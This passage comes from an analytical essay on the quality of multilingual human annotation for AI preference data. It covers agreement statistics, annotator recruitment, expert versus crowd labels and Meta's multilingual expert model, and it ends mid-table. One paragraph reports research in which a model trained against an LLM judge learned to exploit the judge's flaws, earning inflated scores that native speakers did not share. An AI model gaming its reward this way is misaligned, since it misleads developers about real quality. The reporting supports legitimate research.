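| *AfriHate* | Hate, abuse or neutral | Free-marginal kappa | | From 0.46 (Somali, Tigrinya) to 0.81 (Kinyarwanda, Zulu) |

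Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa and can be used with missing labels and graded scales. Like kappa, it is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Free-marginal kappa assumes that chance would spread labels evenly over the categories, so with three categories it always sets chance agreement at one third.

English annotators don't consistently agree with each other more than annotators in other languages do. English ranks fifth of ten languages for agreement in *METAL*. In *MEDAL* it ranks first for overall quality, but French annotators agreed more than English ones on seven of the eight specific faults they looked for, such as repetition and incoherence. Agreement seems to depend more on the project than on the language. In the two hate-speech projects, the lowest of the three languages in one scored well above the highest in the other.

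Some of the variation between languages comes only from how kappa is calculated. Bengali annotators in *METAL* agreed perfectly about problematic content, to two decimal places, but their kappa was 0 because nearly every text got the same label. *I play of the cello* reports a kappa of 0 for 50 Japanese sentence pairs despite high agreement, because a native speaker had selected content for which the native construction was always preferred.

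Nigerian Pidgin shows how much the agreement score for a single language can depend on the method. *NaijaSenti* (2022) found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35 for sentiment in five classes, and 0.46 when it counted only three of them. *AfriSenti* reused the Pidgin tweets and reports 0.60, probably because it used free-marginal kappa on an uneven mix of labels. *AfriSenti* uses that measure because Fleiss' kappa can be low when labels are uneven, even if annotators agree.

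The choice of kappa can also change which language appears to have higher agreement. In *AfriHate*, Twi has a kappa of 0.75 and Swahili 0.55, which correspond to raw agreement of 83% and 70%. But 84% of the final Twi labels are "abusive", so annotators would agree 72% of the time by chance if they assigned labels at random in the final proportions. The equivalent for Swahili is 37%. On these estimates, Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.40 for Twi and 0.53 for Swahili. Readers can calculate the exact values from the individual labels, which both African collections published and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reused to study differences between annotators.

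Agreement thresholds also distort comparisons between languages. *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024) accepted labels in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo only where a group of annotators reached 60% agreement, so the agreement figure could not be low for any of its languages.

### Recruitment and pay

*AfriSenti* and *AfriHate* cover mostly the same languages and measure agreement with the same kappa statistic, so comparing them is the best available way to test whether low agreement comes from the language itself.

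| Language | *AfriSenti* kappa | *AfriHate* kappa | *AfriHate* annotators | Preselected tweets in *AfriHate* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 0.43 | 0.81 | 3 | Yes |
| Zulu | | 0.81 | 3 | Yes |
| Igbo | 0.61 | 0.80 | 6 | Yes |
| Hausa | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3 | Yes |
| Twi | 0.51 | 0.75 | 3 | Yes |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.41 | 0.68 | 7 | No |
| Yoruba | 0.65 | 0.68 | 4 | No |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.60 | 0.65 | 3 | Yes |
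| Amharic | 0.47 | 0.63 | 11 | No |
| Oromo | 0.20 | 0.63 | 9 | No |
| Xhosa | | 0.62 | 3 | Yes |
| Moroccan Arabic | 0.62 | 0.61 | 3 | Yes |
| Swahili | | 0.55 | 5 | No |
| Somali | | 0.46 | 7 | No |
| Tigrinya | 0.51 | 0.46 | 8 | No |

Across the 11 languages with both figures, the correlation is only 0.14. Kinyarwanda ranks near the bottom of one collection and at the top of the other. Eleven languages are too few for a precise estimate, but they give little support to the idea that some languages are inherently hard to annotate.

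In *AfriHate*, annotation teams of only three people had higher agreement than larger teams, with an average kappa of 0.71 against 0.61, although small recruiting pools are a common explanation for poor labels. The project found no annotators for African languages on the usual crowdsourcing platforms, so it recruited and trained native speakers itself and put a native speaker in charge of quality for each language.

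Preselection of tweets explains the small teams' higher agreement better than team size does. In eight languages, the organisers had other annotators pick out tweets that looked hateful or abusive before the main labelling began, which left fewer borderline cases. All seven small teams worked on preselected tweets. Igbo, the only language with both preselection and a larger team, has a kappa of 0.80. Among the seven languages without preselection, team size shows no clear relation to agreement.

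A small pool can still hurt quality if it forces a project to accept unsuitable annotators. *AfriSenti* had trouble finding Oromo annotators with a computer and reliable internet, and it reported severe problems with their labels even after training them. *AfriHate* reached an agreement score of 0.63 in Oromo with nine annotators. *AfriSenti* had the same practical difficulties in Tigrinya but reached a kappa of 0.51, so poor working conditions don't always lead to poor agreement.

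Kappa between annotators can't distinguish careless people from careful people with different standards. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* separated the two by having annotators label some tweets twice:

| Language | Annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels (alpha) | Agreement between annotators (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Bulgarian | 0.72 | 0.37 |
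| German | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Albanian | 0.45 | 0.13 |

The German annotators were nearly as consistent with themselves as the English ones, but they agreed with one another far less. They seem to have applied different standards, which shared training or adjudication might fix. The Albanian annotators often contradicted their own earlier choices, so the cause was carelessness, weak skill or tweets with no clear sentiment. Preference projects in any language could check self-consistency by giving each annotator a few items twice, which adds little work.

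There is less evidence on pay. *AfriSenti* thanks "volunteer annotators", while *AfriHate* paid more than the minimum wage and reports higher agreement in nine of the 11 shared languages. The tasks and the preselection also differed, so the higher agreement can't clearly be attributed to pay. *CARE* paid $18 an hour in all three of its languages. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Translated promised at least the local minimum wage and Scale AI adjusted pay for skill and the cost of living, so pay is another difference between the multilingual and English subsets. None of these projects varied pay within a language to test its effect.

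### Dialect, script and instructions in English

Languages with several dialects or scripts ought to produce more disagreement, and annotators report specific cases. The Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Written Hausa and Yoruba usually leave out tone marks, so *baba* in a Hausa social media post can mean "dad" or "mum". Xitsonga annotators in *AfriSenti* had to handle two variants of the language, and some tweets included other Mozambican languages that the annotators didn't know.

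Yet Hausa and Yoruba had the two highest kappas in *AfriSenti*. Its Moroccan tweets were in Arabic and Latin script and its Algerian ones only in Arabic script, but Moroccan annotators agreed more (0.62 against 0.41). *AfriSenti* attributes the low Algerian agreement mostly to sarcasm. In *AfriHate*, Algerian annotators agreed more than Moroccan ones (0.68 against 0.61). Dialect and script probably cause disagreement over particular texts, but they don't predict which languages will have low kappas.

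English instructions might also cause problems for annotators working in other languages. The published guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference are in English, and all annotators had to justify their choices in English. The multilingual annotators wrote shorter justifications, averaging 144 characters compared with 228 for general English prompts. This may be due to the effort of writing in a second language, or just to a different vendor's practices.

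Common instructions can work well across languages. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* used standardised guidelines and cultural training for separate English, Urdu and Spanish teams, and their kappas were between 0.80 and 0.83. All three teams also labelled 510 tweets in English translation, with a kappa of 0.79. This shows that the teams shared a standard, but not whether they would agree on subtleties that the translation removed. None of the studies here compared annotators given English guidelines with annotators given the same guidelines in their own language.

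Agreement may depend on the language of the texts being judged. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), annotators judged whether documents were relevant to questions about territorial disputes. For Chinese, alpha was 0.47 when the documents were in English and 0.90 when they were in Chinese, an improvement the paper attributes to native-language annotation. For Korean, alpha was 0.59 with English documents and 0.54 with Korean ones. Reading in a second language may have lowered agreement among the Chinese annotators, but the Korean result makes it doubtful that this happens in every language.

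### Culture and the quality of the texts

Annotators can know a language well and still miss what a writer from another country means. *EmoMent* (2022) asked Sri Lankan specialists to label emotions in posts about mental health. Their Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.90 on posts from Sri Lanka and 0.74 on posts from India. *EmoMent* attributes the difference to the specialists' better knowledge of Sri Lankan life. That is plausible, but the Indian posts may instead have been harder to label, and the study had no Indian annotators to check this.

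Agreement also depends on the quality of the texts, and it can be highest in the languages where models are weakest. In *Generating bilingual example sentences with large language models as lexicography assistants* (2024), people rated dictionary examples that models had written in French, Indonesian and Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Agreement was fairly high for Tetun and low for the other two. The researchers suspect that the Tetun sentences contained more glaring mistakes, so rating them required less subtle judgement. The French sentences met every quality criterion more than 95% of the time, which left raters little room to agree more often than chance would predict.

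The same should be true of preference labels. If one Tetun answer is gibberish and the other is readable, every annotator will pick the readable one. As models get better at Tetun, the choice will depend on tone and idiom, and kappa may fall even though the annotators are as skilled as before. Comparing a language's kappa from year to year can therefore mislead a developer who has changed the source of the responses.

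### Why high agreement can hide wrong labels

The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines state, "It is reasonable to assume the user is fluent in English". An English answer to a Chinese prompt loses two points for clarity, while a Japanese answer to the same prompt loses four. Annotators who follow this rule will agree with one another, but a user who reads only Chinese may find both answers equally useless.

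Filtering for agreement can also remove the correct label. Suppose four people compare the messages to the landlord, with the *aap* version first. Three have weak Hindi and mildly prefer the *tum* version, giving scores of +1, +1 and +2. The fourth, a professional translator, sees that *tum* would offend the landlord and gives −3. A filter that keeps the three closest labels deletes the translator's, and the pair enters the dataset with a rounded score of +1 and no recorded disagreement about which message is better.

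If this happens often, a check like HelpSteer2's, which removed annotators who regularly disagreed with the others, could remove the translator from the project. That would raise kappa but make the labels worse.

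## Experts compared with other annotators

A filter that deletes the translator's label does harm only when the translator is right and the other three annotators are wrong. The most direct way to measure how often this happens is to have both kinds of annotator label the same responses and compare their labels, but few projects have done this. HelpSteer3-Preference used specialists for science and code, but each group labelled its own subset, so their labels can't be compared with those of less qualified annotators on the same pairs.

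The experts in these comparisons are people, not language-specialised models, and "expert" can refer to several separate advantages. In the tenant's message, a native Hindi speaker would immediately notice that *tum* is wrong for an elderly landlord. Linguistic training helps her name the error and label it consistently. With subject knowledge, she could judge whether the tenant's request makes sense under his lease, and if she lived in Lucknow, she would know how people there ask a landlord for a favour. A project can also give any annotator clearer instructions, more practice and better pay. A professional translator on a well-run project may have all these advantages. If her labels are better, a developer who wants to repeat the result in Thai needs to know which advantage improved them.

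### MENLO's vendor annotators and experts

For preference data, Meta's *MENLO* project (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such a comparison. It collected 6,423 pairs of responses in 47 language varieties, counting Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters separately. The researchers wrote English prompt templates that evoke a local setting, such as one asking how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering. Native speakers from each region translated the templates and filled in local details. At least three annotators then graded two responses to each prompt, shown in random order, from 1 to 5. The responses came from GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5.

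Each prompt tests one of four dimensions:

| Dimension | Question for the annotator | Krippendorff's alpha | Pairs of grades within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Is it coherent, clear and free of grammatical errors? | 0.82 | 82% |
| Tone | Is it helpful, insightful, engaging and fair? | 0.86 | 77% |
| Localized tone | Does it use local expressions and respect the culture? | 0.83 | 82% |
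| Localized factuality | Is it correct, complete and grounded in the local context? | 0.84 | 78% |

Each dimension has a written rubric that describes the five grades. On the politeness rubric, a response gets the lowest grade if its formality doesn't suit the occasion, a middling grade if it makes no serious error but misses the best politeness markers, and the highest grade if its tone fits perfectly. An annotator who follows this rubric will look for honorifics in the message to the landlord. The rubric doesn't specify which Hindi pronoun a landlord expects, so she still has to rely on her own command of the language.

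For *MENLO*, an outside vendor supplied most of the annotators, checked their identity and location, and required a certificate of fluency. Whitehouse and colleagues also hired one expert annotator for each of 43 languages, after a 30-minute interview in the language. Both groups had to pass practice tests, but the examples were in English, so the tests measured their grasp of the guidelines rather than their Hindi or Thai. The experts also had live training and two or three question sessions a week, compared with one for the vendor's annotators. *MENLO* doesn't list a linguistics degree or translation experience among the requirements, and its experts differed from the vendor's annotators mainly in how closely they worked with the researchers.

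The experts labelled a subset of the pairs to serve as gold items, and the team compared the vendor's labels with theirs to find severe errors, blind spots and misread guidelines. Whitehouse and colleagues don't report how often the two groups agreed. Agreement rates for each language would have given developers a rough estimate of the flip rate in vendor labels. The estimate would have been rough because each language had only one expert, with nobody to check their labels. For example, a Hindi expert from Delhi might mark down *ham* for "I" where three vendor annotators from Lucknow had rightly accepted it.

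When *MENLO* tests LLM judges, it uses the expert's grades where they exist and the average of the other annotators' grades elsewhere. Under this rule, the lone translator's verdict on the landlord's message would be treated as the correct answer, whereas HelpSteer3-Preference would have deleted it. Neither project has published evidence that its rule gives better labels than the other's.

The evidence on instructions is better. Before the main project, Whitehouse and colleagues ran a pilot on localized tone in Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian, languages that members of the team spoke. Even the researchers struggled to agree. They then revised the prompts, made the guidelines more concrete and built a new annotation tool. The share of grades within one point of each other rose from 75% in the pilot to 84% in the main project. In Hindi and German it rose from 74% to 92%, but in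 Italian it fell from 79% to 71%. Because the prompts changed along with the guidelines, clearer instructions may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the pilot shows that people who speak a language well and care about the project can apply quite different standards.

Agreement in the main project varied little by language. Average alpha ranged from 0.79 (Czech, Russian and European Spanish) to 0.85 (Gujarati and Swahili), with Hindi and British English at 0.83. These alphas look too high, given that 20% of all pairs of grades were at least two points apart. That puts the average squared distance between grades at 0.8 or more. Based on the published standard deviation of grades (1.20), chance would produce about 2.88, so an alpha based on squared distances could not exceed 0.72. *MENLO* may have used another definition of distance, or individual grades may vary more than the published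 figure suggests. In either case, an alpha of 0.84 here doesn't mean that annotators rarely disagreed.

### How MENLO's LLM judges compared with people

*MENLO* tested general models as LLM judges on about 1,770 pairs. Each judge graded both responses in a pair, and the grades implied which one was better or whether they tied. Judges did much better when given both responses at once. GPT-4.1 got the outcome right for 42% of pairs when grading each response alone and 59% when grading the two together. Adding the human rubrics to the judge's instructions raised the average by 2.5 points for single responses and by about 1 point for pairs.

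Whitehouse and colleagues also trained two judges on about 4,400 of the human-labelled pairs, mainly by reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching the human grades and preferences.

| Judge | Same grade as people | Same preference as people | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, one response at a time | 31% | 40% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o, untrained, pairs | 41% | 58% | 0.86 |
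| GPT-4.1, untrained, pairs | 44% | 59% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained, pairs | 43% | 57% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained, pairs | 47% | 60% | 0.87 |
| Llama 4 Scout, untrained, pairs | 42% | 56% | 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout, trained, pairs | 51% | 61% | 0.90 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that untrained judges are worse than human annotators and that their best trained judge is on par with them, but the table doesn't settle either claim. Untrained GPT-4o had a higher alpha than people had with one another (0.86 against 0.84), yet it gave the same grade as people only 41% of the time. *MENLO* doesn't report how often a single human annotator matches the merged labels, so a judge that matches 61% of preferences could be much worse than a vendor annotator or nearly as good.

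The judges were weakest on localized factuality, where untrained judges that saw both responses matched 38 to 43% of human preferences, compared with 60 to 70% for tone. Training did not improve the factuality results. Qwen3-4B trained on English labels alone matched 56% of preferences across all languages, slightly less than before training. But the English set was a small part of the data, so its size may explain the poor result just as well as its language does.

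A final experiment shows a larger gap between judges and people. Whitehouse and colleagues used the trained Qwen3-4B judge as a reward model to train another copy of Qwen3-4B. Native speakers of ten languages, including Hindi and Thai, then compared its responses with those of the original model. They preferred the new model's response in 56% of cases and the original's in 35%. On the same ten languages, the trained Llama 4 Scout judge preferred the original's response in only 10% of cases. The average improvement on the five-point scale was 0.86 points according to the judge and 0.36 according to the native speakers.

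Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that the judges reward a "stylistic caricature" of native speech. Both judges were trained on the same human labels, so the second probably shared some of the first one's flaws, which the new model had learned to exploit. A Hindi message full of local idioms might get a high rating from such a judge but irritate the landlord who receives it.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

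Researchers in machine translation have compared experts with other annotators more directly. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators judge the outputs of the best systems from a 2020 translation competition, for English to German and Chinese to English. Crowd workers had already rated the quality of the same translations for the competition. The professionals saw the full document and marked each error, recording its type and severity, and a formula turned the marks into a score.

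The professionals' ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd workers'. The crowd workers ranked several machine systems above some of the human translations, while the professionals clearly preferred the human translations. Some automatic measures agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

That comparison changed both the raters and the method, but Freitag and colleagues also had professionals and a new group of crowd workers give each translation a single overall score on the same scale. The professionals again scored the human translations highest, while the crowd workers did not do so consistently. The difference therefore came at least partly from the raters. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of training, command of the two languages and care, because the professionals probably had more of all three.

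Marking errors should also help outside translation, because annotators have to look for the wrong words and a second person can check what they marked. An annotator who gives only an overall score can reward a smooth sentence without noticing that it is missing a "not". On the tenant's message, an annotator might mark *tum* as a serious error and the translated opening as a minor one, details that a simple preference for the other response would not record.

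Rating translations differs from preference labelling because a professional can check a translation against its source text and show that a sentence is wrong. Two good annotators may prefer different chatbot answers, with no source text to settle the disagreement. Professional translators have probably also practised the skill that Freitag and colleagues tested, so their advantage may be smaller when they choose between two chatbot answers, such as advice about a sick dog.

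### Do annotators need to be native speakers?

*Rethinking Annotation* (Yoo, Putri and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence against requiring native speakers. The study compared labels from native speakers with those from 36 basic, intermediate and advanced learners of English, Korean or Indonesian. The four tasks were to decide whether a text was positive or negative, decide whether one sentence followed from another, find names, and find the answer to a question in a passage. All the items came from existing datasets with known answers. Half of the learners could use a dictionary, and the others saw a machine translation into a language they knew.

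| Annotators | Correct out of 10 | Agreement (F1) | Minutes for 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 8.53 | 0.77 | 4.07 |
| Learners with a dictionary | 7.72 | 0.70 | 6.92 |
| Learners with machine translation | 7.31 | 0.67 | 6.49 |

F1 here measures how much two annotators' answers overlap, and identical answers score 1. Intermediate learners did about as well as advanced ones, while beginners often failed on difficult items. After a majority vote, native speakers' labels were wrong on 19 of 120 items and learners' labels on 21.5. Yoo and colleagues conclude that learners' combined labels can be nearly as accurate as native speakers'. They also cite a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues, in which combining a few non-experts' labels matched one expert's on certain simple tasks.

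The majority votes make the learners look a little too good. A native speaker was wrong about 15% of the time, so if errors were independent, a majority of three would be wrong on about 7 of the 120 items. The native speakers were wrong on 19, slightly more than the 18 or so expected from one of them working alone. For learners, who were wrong about 25% of the time, independence predicts 19 errors, which is close to the actual 21.5. (This is a rough calculation, because two of the tasks gave partial credit.)

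Native speakers therefore seem to have missed the same items as one another, most likely because some of the "known" answers were wrong or impossible to work out. Yoo and colleagues describe such items in the Korean film reviews, where the answer came from the reviewer's star rating and the text didn't always reveal it, so knowing more Korean wouldn't help. If a dozen of the 120 answers were faulty, native speakers would have made about 7 real errors and learners about 9 or 10, which would make the small gap between them noticeable.

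This comparison isolates the effect of native command better than the others. Both groups annotated the same items, and none of the learners had experience of data annotation. The remaining difference is that the learners had dictionaries or translations. But the tasks were about what a text means, while preference labels often depend on how it sounds. A learner can look up every word of both messages to the landlord and find that they mean the same thing. Machine translation would help even less, since it hides the choice between *aap* and *tum*, and it was also the less helpful aid in the experiment. The results support using intermediate learners to check whether an answer is correct or follows instructions, but not to judge politeness or idiom.

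A project that wants native speakers also has to identify them. In *The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Pavlick, Post and colleagues (2014) tested workers on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They posted 10,000 words in each of 100 languages and paid workers 15 cents to translate ten words into English, two of which had known translations. The 5,281 participants came from 106 countries, including 1,998 from India and 866 from the United States. Among the bilingual workers who named a native language, 253 named Tamil, 149 Hindi and only 22 Thai.

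Translation quality varied widely between languages. Among languages with at least 50 workers, Portuguese ranked highest and Tibetan lowest. Indonesian ranked well above Hindi, although Hindi had far more native speakers on the site, so a large pool of workers evidently didn't guarantee good translations.

Some of the apparent skill also came from Google Translate. Pavlick and colleagues had displayed the words as images so that nobody could paste them into a translation tool, but workers could still type them in. The test words could not be used to detect workers who did this, because Google usually translated those words correctly. Pavlick and colleagues therefore compared every worker's answers with Google's and removed the 500 workers (over 9% of the workforce) with the highest overlap, all above 70%. Some of them may have been honest, since a good translator will often choose the same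 word as Google.

An annotator could ask a chatbot which of two responses is better, and a gold item wouldn't detect this if the chatbot was right. *MENLO*'s language interviews are a better defence than a questionnaire, at least against people who don't speak the language at all.

Pavlick and colleagues also cite two studies that favour crowd workers. Zaidan and Callison-Burch (2011) obtained professional-quality translations of Urdu by collecting several amateur versions of each sentence. Zbib and colleagues (2013) found that crowd translations worked as well as professional ones for training a translation system, at a fifth of the cost. Both studies collected translations, which are harder to fake than a choice between A and B and easier to improve by selecting the best of several versions.

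### What local residents notice and what they miss

*JuICE* (2026) describes a dataset that tests local knowledge that even a fluent speaker may lack, such as what people in Seoul eat at a football match. The annotators were 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. They marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 chatbot responses, which were stories, creative ideas and practical advice. Two annotators and two LLM judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, read each response independently. The annotators then checked each other's findings and the models'. An error entered the dataset only if every human checker accepted it.

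| Country and language of the responses | Native speakers | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 2.44 (64%) | 1.55 (84%) | 1.65 (86%) |
| South Korea, Korean | 1.93 (79%) | 4.90 (91%) | 3.13 (92%) |
| South Korea, English | 2.02 (82%) | 4.80 (91%) | 2.49 (91%) |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 3.46 (72%) | 3.88 (88%) | 3.78 (88%) |
| Indonesia, English | 2.02 (76%) | 4.38 (89%) | 2.29 (90%) |
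| Bangladesh, Bengali | 2.92 (87%) | 9.47 (91%) | 6.57 (93%) |
| Bangladesh, English | 1.00 (73%) | 4.99 (88%) | 2.91 (87%) |

Each cell gives the average number of errors marked per response and, in brackets, how often human checkers agreed with them.

Native speakers overlooked many errors. The finished dataset has about 11.6 errors per Bengali response, and the two readers found at most about half of them, even if the figure of 2.92 is per person and they never marked the same error. They accepted most of the additional errors that the models found, so they knew enough to recognize these errors but hadn't noticed them. An annotator who compares two long Bengali answers probably overlooks many errors in both, however good her Bengali is.

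Native speakers and the models found different mixes of errors. *JuICE* calls an error "thin" if it is a plain mistake of language or fact, such as writing *kacang kedelai* (soybeans) for soy milk in Indonesian. A "thick" error takes interpretation to recognise, such as presenting the scent of jasmine as peaceful in a story when many Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and spirits. Thick errors made up 46.5% of what native speakers found, compared with 39.1% for Gemini and 24.0% for GPT-5.1. Another Gemini model sorted the errors into these categories, and its agreement with a human sorter was moderate (a kappa of 0.56, against 0.59 between two humans). So the smaller gap, between people and Gemini, is less certain than the gap between people and GPT-5.1.

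*JuICE* then tested ten newer or smaller models on the finished dataset, and the best found only 48% of the errors that native speakers had originally marked. Across all validated errors, the six strongest judges found 36 to 72% of language mistakes but only 19 to 31% of cases where a response left out essential cultural context, such as omitting Catholicism and Confucianism from a list of Indonesia's minority religions. Giving one open model definitions and examples of each kind of error raised the share of errors it found from 34% to 39%, but lowered the share of its findings that were correct from 60% to 52%.

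The table also shows that human checkers accepted the models' findings more often than each other's. The models' findings were mostly easier to verify. Responses for the United States had the highest share of thick errors among human findings (70%) and the lowest acceptance rate. Checkers may also have accepted a model's explanation because it sounded confident, as the people in Wu's experiment defended choices they had never made.

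Comparing English responses with local-language ones partly separates the effect of local knowledge from that of fluency in the local language. Korean annotators marked about as many errors in English responses about Korea as in Korean ones, and a larger share of the errors in English were cultural. Their command of Korean can't explain most of the errors they found in English. In Bangladesh, the number of errors marked fell from 2.92 in Bengali responses to 1.00 in English ones, probably because many of the errors in Bengali were language mistakes. A full test would also need fluent English readers who have never lived in Korea, to show how many of the errors an outsider would catch.

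These annotators were residents rather than language professionals, and the researchers recruited most of them through universities and Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Four in five of the Korean annotators were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Older Indonesians or rural Bangladeshis might have marked different errors. Marking errors also differs from choosing between responses, since a reader may notice the jasmine and still prefer that story.

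### The untested parts of expertise

None of these studies isolates the effect of subject knowledge or pay. A doctor who reads Hindi moderately well might label medical answers better or worse than a Hindi translator with no medical training, probably depending on whether the two responses differ in their facts or in their wording. *JuICE* reports paying more than each country's minimum wage and *MENLO* reports that pay followed local regulations, but neither offered different rates for the same work. Linguistic training remains untested for preference labels, because Freitag and colleagues studied translations and *MENLO* didn't select its experts for their training in linguistics.

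A developer could test any of these with a modest experiment. To find out what linguistic training adds in Hindi, for instance, the developer could recruit linguists and other educated native speakers from the same city and have both groups label the same pairs, with the same guidelines and pay. If one group errs on 20% of pairs and the other on 10%, about 200 labels from each group on gold items would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Making the gold items is the hard part. If linguists alone decide the correct answers, the linguists in the experiment will have an unfair advantage, so a panel that also includes ordinary native speakers should agree on the answers before the experiment and drop any pairs it can't agree on.

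## A language-specialised model as the writer of the compared responses

Annotators can only judge the responses they are given. For Llama 3, Meta tried to improve those responses with its multilingual expert, a language-specialised model that began as a copy of Llama 3.

### How Meta built and used the model

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, explains why the company wanted such a copy. Llama 3 learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which only about 8% were multilingual. Meta therefore took these steps:

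1. It branched off a copy of the main model before pre-training, the long first stage of learning to predict text, had finished.
2. It continued to pre-train the copy on a mix with 90% multilingual tokens.
3. It taught the copy to follow instructions, using the same methods as for the main model, including a reward model and DPO.
4. It used the copy to collect annotations in languages other than English until the main model's pre-training was complete.

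The report gives no length for the extra training. Meta built a code expert in the same way, on 1 trillion tokens that were more than 85% code. If the multilingual copy was also trained on 1 trillion tokens, about 900 billion of them were multilingual, compared with roughly 1.25 trillion in the entire main run.

Meta used the code expert for much longer than the multilingual expert. The code expert helped collect human annotations throughout the later rounds of training and wrote candidate answers to coding prompts. The multilingual expert's work ended when the main model was ready. Perhaps the main model wrote well enough in the other languages by then, but Meta doesn't say so.

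Meta says the model helped it collect "higher quality human annotations". People still gave the labels. Meta doesn't specify what the model did, but its general procedure suggests that the model wrote responses for annotators to compare. For each prompt, Meta took one response from each of two models, which could have different strengths (Meta's example is code expertise). After grading their preference on the four-step scale, annotators could edit the better response or tell the model how to improve it. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses, with the edited one on top.

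A multilingual expert model fits easily into this procedure, but it may also have drafted example answers for linguists and native speakers to correct. It is also unclear whether the model wrote both responses in a pair or only one. Meta published no comparison of labels collected with and without it, so the case for the method rests on an argument and indirect evidence.

### The argument for a specialised writer

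Suppose Meta had instead given the tenant's prompt to an unfinished, mostly English model. Such a model writes unnatural Hindi, so both messages to the landlord use *tum* and open with a translated greeting. They differ only trivially, such as by an extra word of thanks, and the annotator marks one "marginally better". Meta discards labels that weak. If the annotator edits the message, she has to rewrite most of it. A reward model trained on such messages later has to rank the finished model's much better Hindi, which is unlike anything in its training data.

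Using a language-specialised model to write the responses should help at each of these points. The evidence is good for the claim about unnatural text but much weaker for the rest.

### The English accent in other languages

Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, had six models describe 3,722 Wikipedia topics in English, French and Chinese, and compared the results with human-written text. For vocabulary, they measured how far word frequencies differed, using a divergence that is zero when the frequencies are identical. For grammar, they turned each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations and compared the mix of tree structures.

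Two sets of human texts also differ somewhat from each other, so the vocabulary columns below show each model's divergence from human text minus the divergence between human texts. The grammar columns show the original scores, which can be compared between models but not between languages.

| Model | Vocabulary, English | Vocabulary, French | Vocabulary, Chinese | Grammar, French | Grammar, Chinese |
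|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | 0.2 | 4.5 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 2.1 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 14.7 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.9 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 17.9 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.7 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 7.3 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 24.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 2.2 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 20.7 |

Every model's vocabulary is further from human usage in French and Chinese than in English. The errors also resemble English. For example, English often uses a pronoun, an auxiliary and a verb in sequence, as in "he was named". In 40,000 three-word sequences, this pattern appeared 175 times in human English and 10 times in human Chinese, but 56 times in Llama-3.1's Chinese. On a plot of sentence structures, Llama-3.1's Chinese lies closer to human English than to human Chinese, although such plots can distort distances.

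Training on more of the target language may not be enough to remove the accent. Qwen, made by a Chinese company, was probably trained on more Chinese text than Llama. Qwen2 answered 80% of questions correctly on CMMLU, a test of knowledge in Chinese, compared with 55% for Llama-3.1, yet its Chinese was less natural on both measures. Guo and colleagues suspect that the cause is machine-written text in Qwen's pre-training data. They could not check, because none of the developers has published its full data. If they are right, a branch trained on 90% multilingual text will write well only if people wrote most of that text.

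The table also allows a rough check of Meta's multilingual expert. Meta intended Llama-3 for use in English and Llama-3.1 for several languages, so any benefit from the expert should appear in Llama-3.1. Its grammar score improved on Llama-3's by 37% in French, compared with 5% in English. But it also improved by 33% in Chinese, which is not among the seven languages for which Meta says it gathered multilingual training examples. Either the benefit carried over to Chinese, or something other than the annotations improved both languages.

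Guo and colleagues also tried to check their measures with human annotators, who found it hard to judge naturalness from individual responses. One passive sentence in a Chinese answer looks fine, and only someone who read hundreds of answers would notice that the passive is overused. This weakens the claim that natural responses produce better labels, since annotators can't reward a difference they don't notice. But DPO trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, including any stiff phrasing the annotators missed, so a specialised writer could improve the final model even if the labels were no better.

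### Pairs need contrast as well as quality

The argument also assumes that two poor responses differ only in unimportant ways, but this holds only for faults that both share. One clumsy message may ask for a week and the other for a month, for example, and any annotator can choose correctly between them.

The mathematics of the reward model shows why shared faults matter. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, $r = \sum_k w_k f_k$, where one feature is 1 if the message says *aap* and 0 if it says *tum*. For a labelled pair, the Bradley-Terry training step changes the weight of feature $k$ in proportion to

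$$\big(1-\sigma(\Delta r)\big)\,\big(f_k(\text{winner}) - f_k(\text{loser})\big)$$

where $\Delta r$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. If both messages say *tum*, the second bracket is zero and the weight on *aap* doesn't move. Real reward models are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they too learn from differences within pairs.

The bracket is also zero if both messages say *aap*. Two excellent responses teach the reward model as little about the pronoun as two bad ones do. Suppose a general model uses *aap* for the landlord 10% of the time and a specialised one 95% of the time. If the two responses in a pair are independent, the share of pairs that differ in the pronoun is:

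| Who writes the pair | Pairs with one *aap* and one *tum* |
|---|---|
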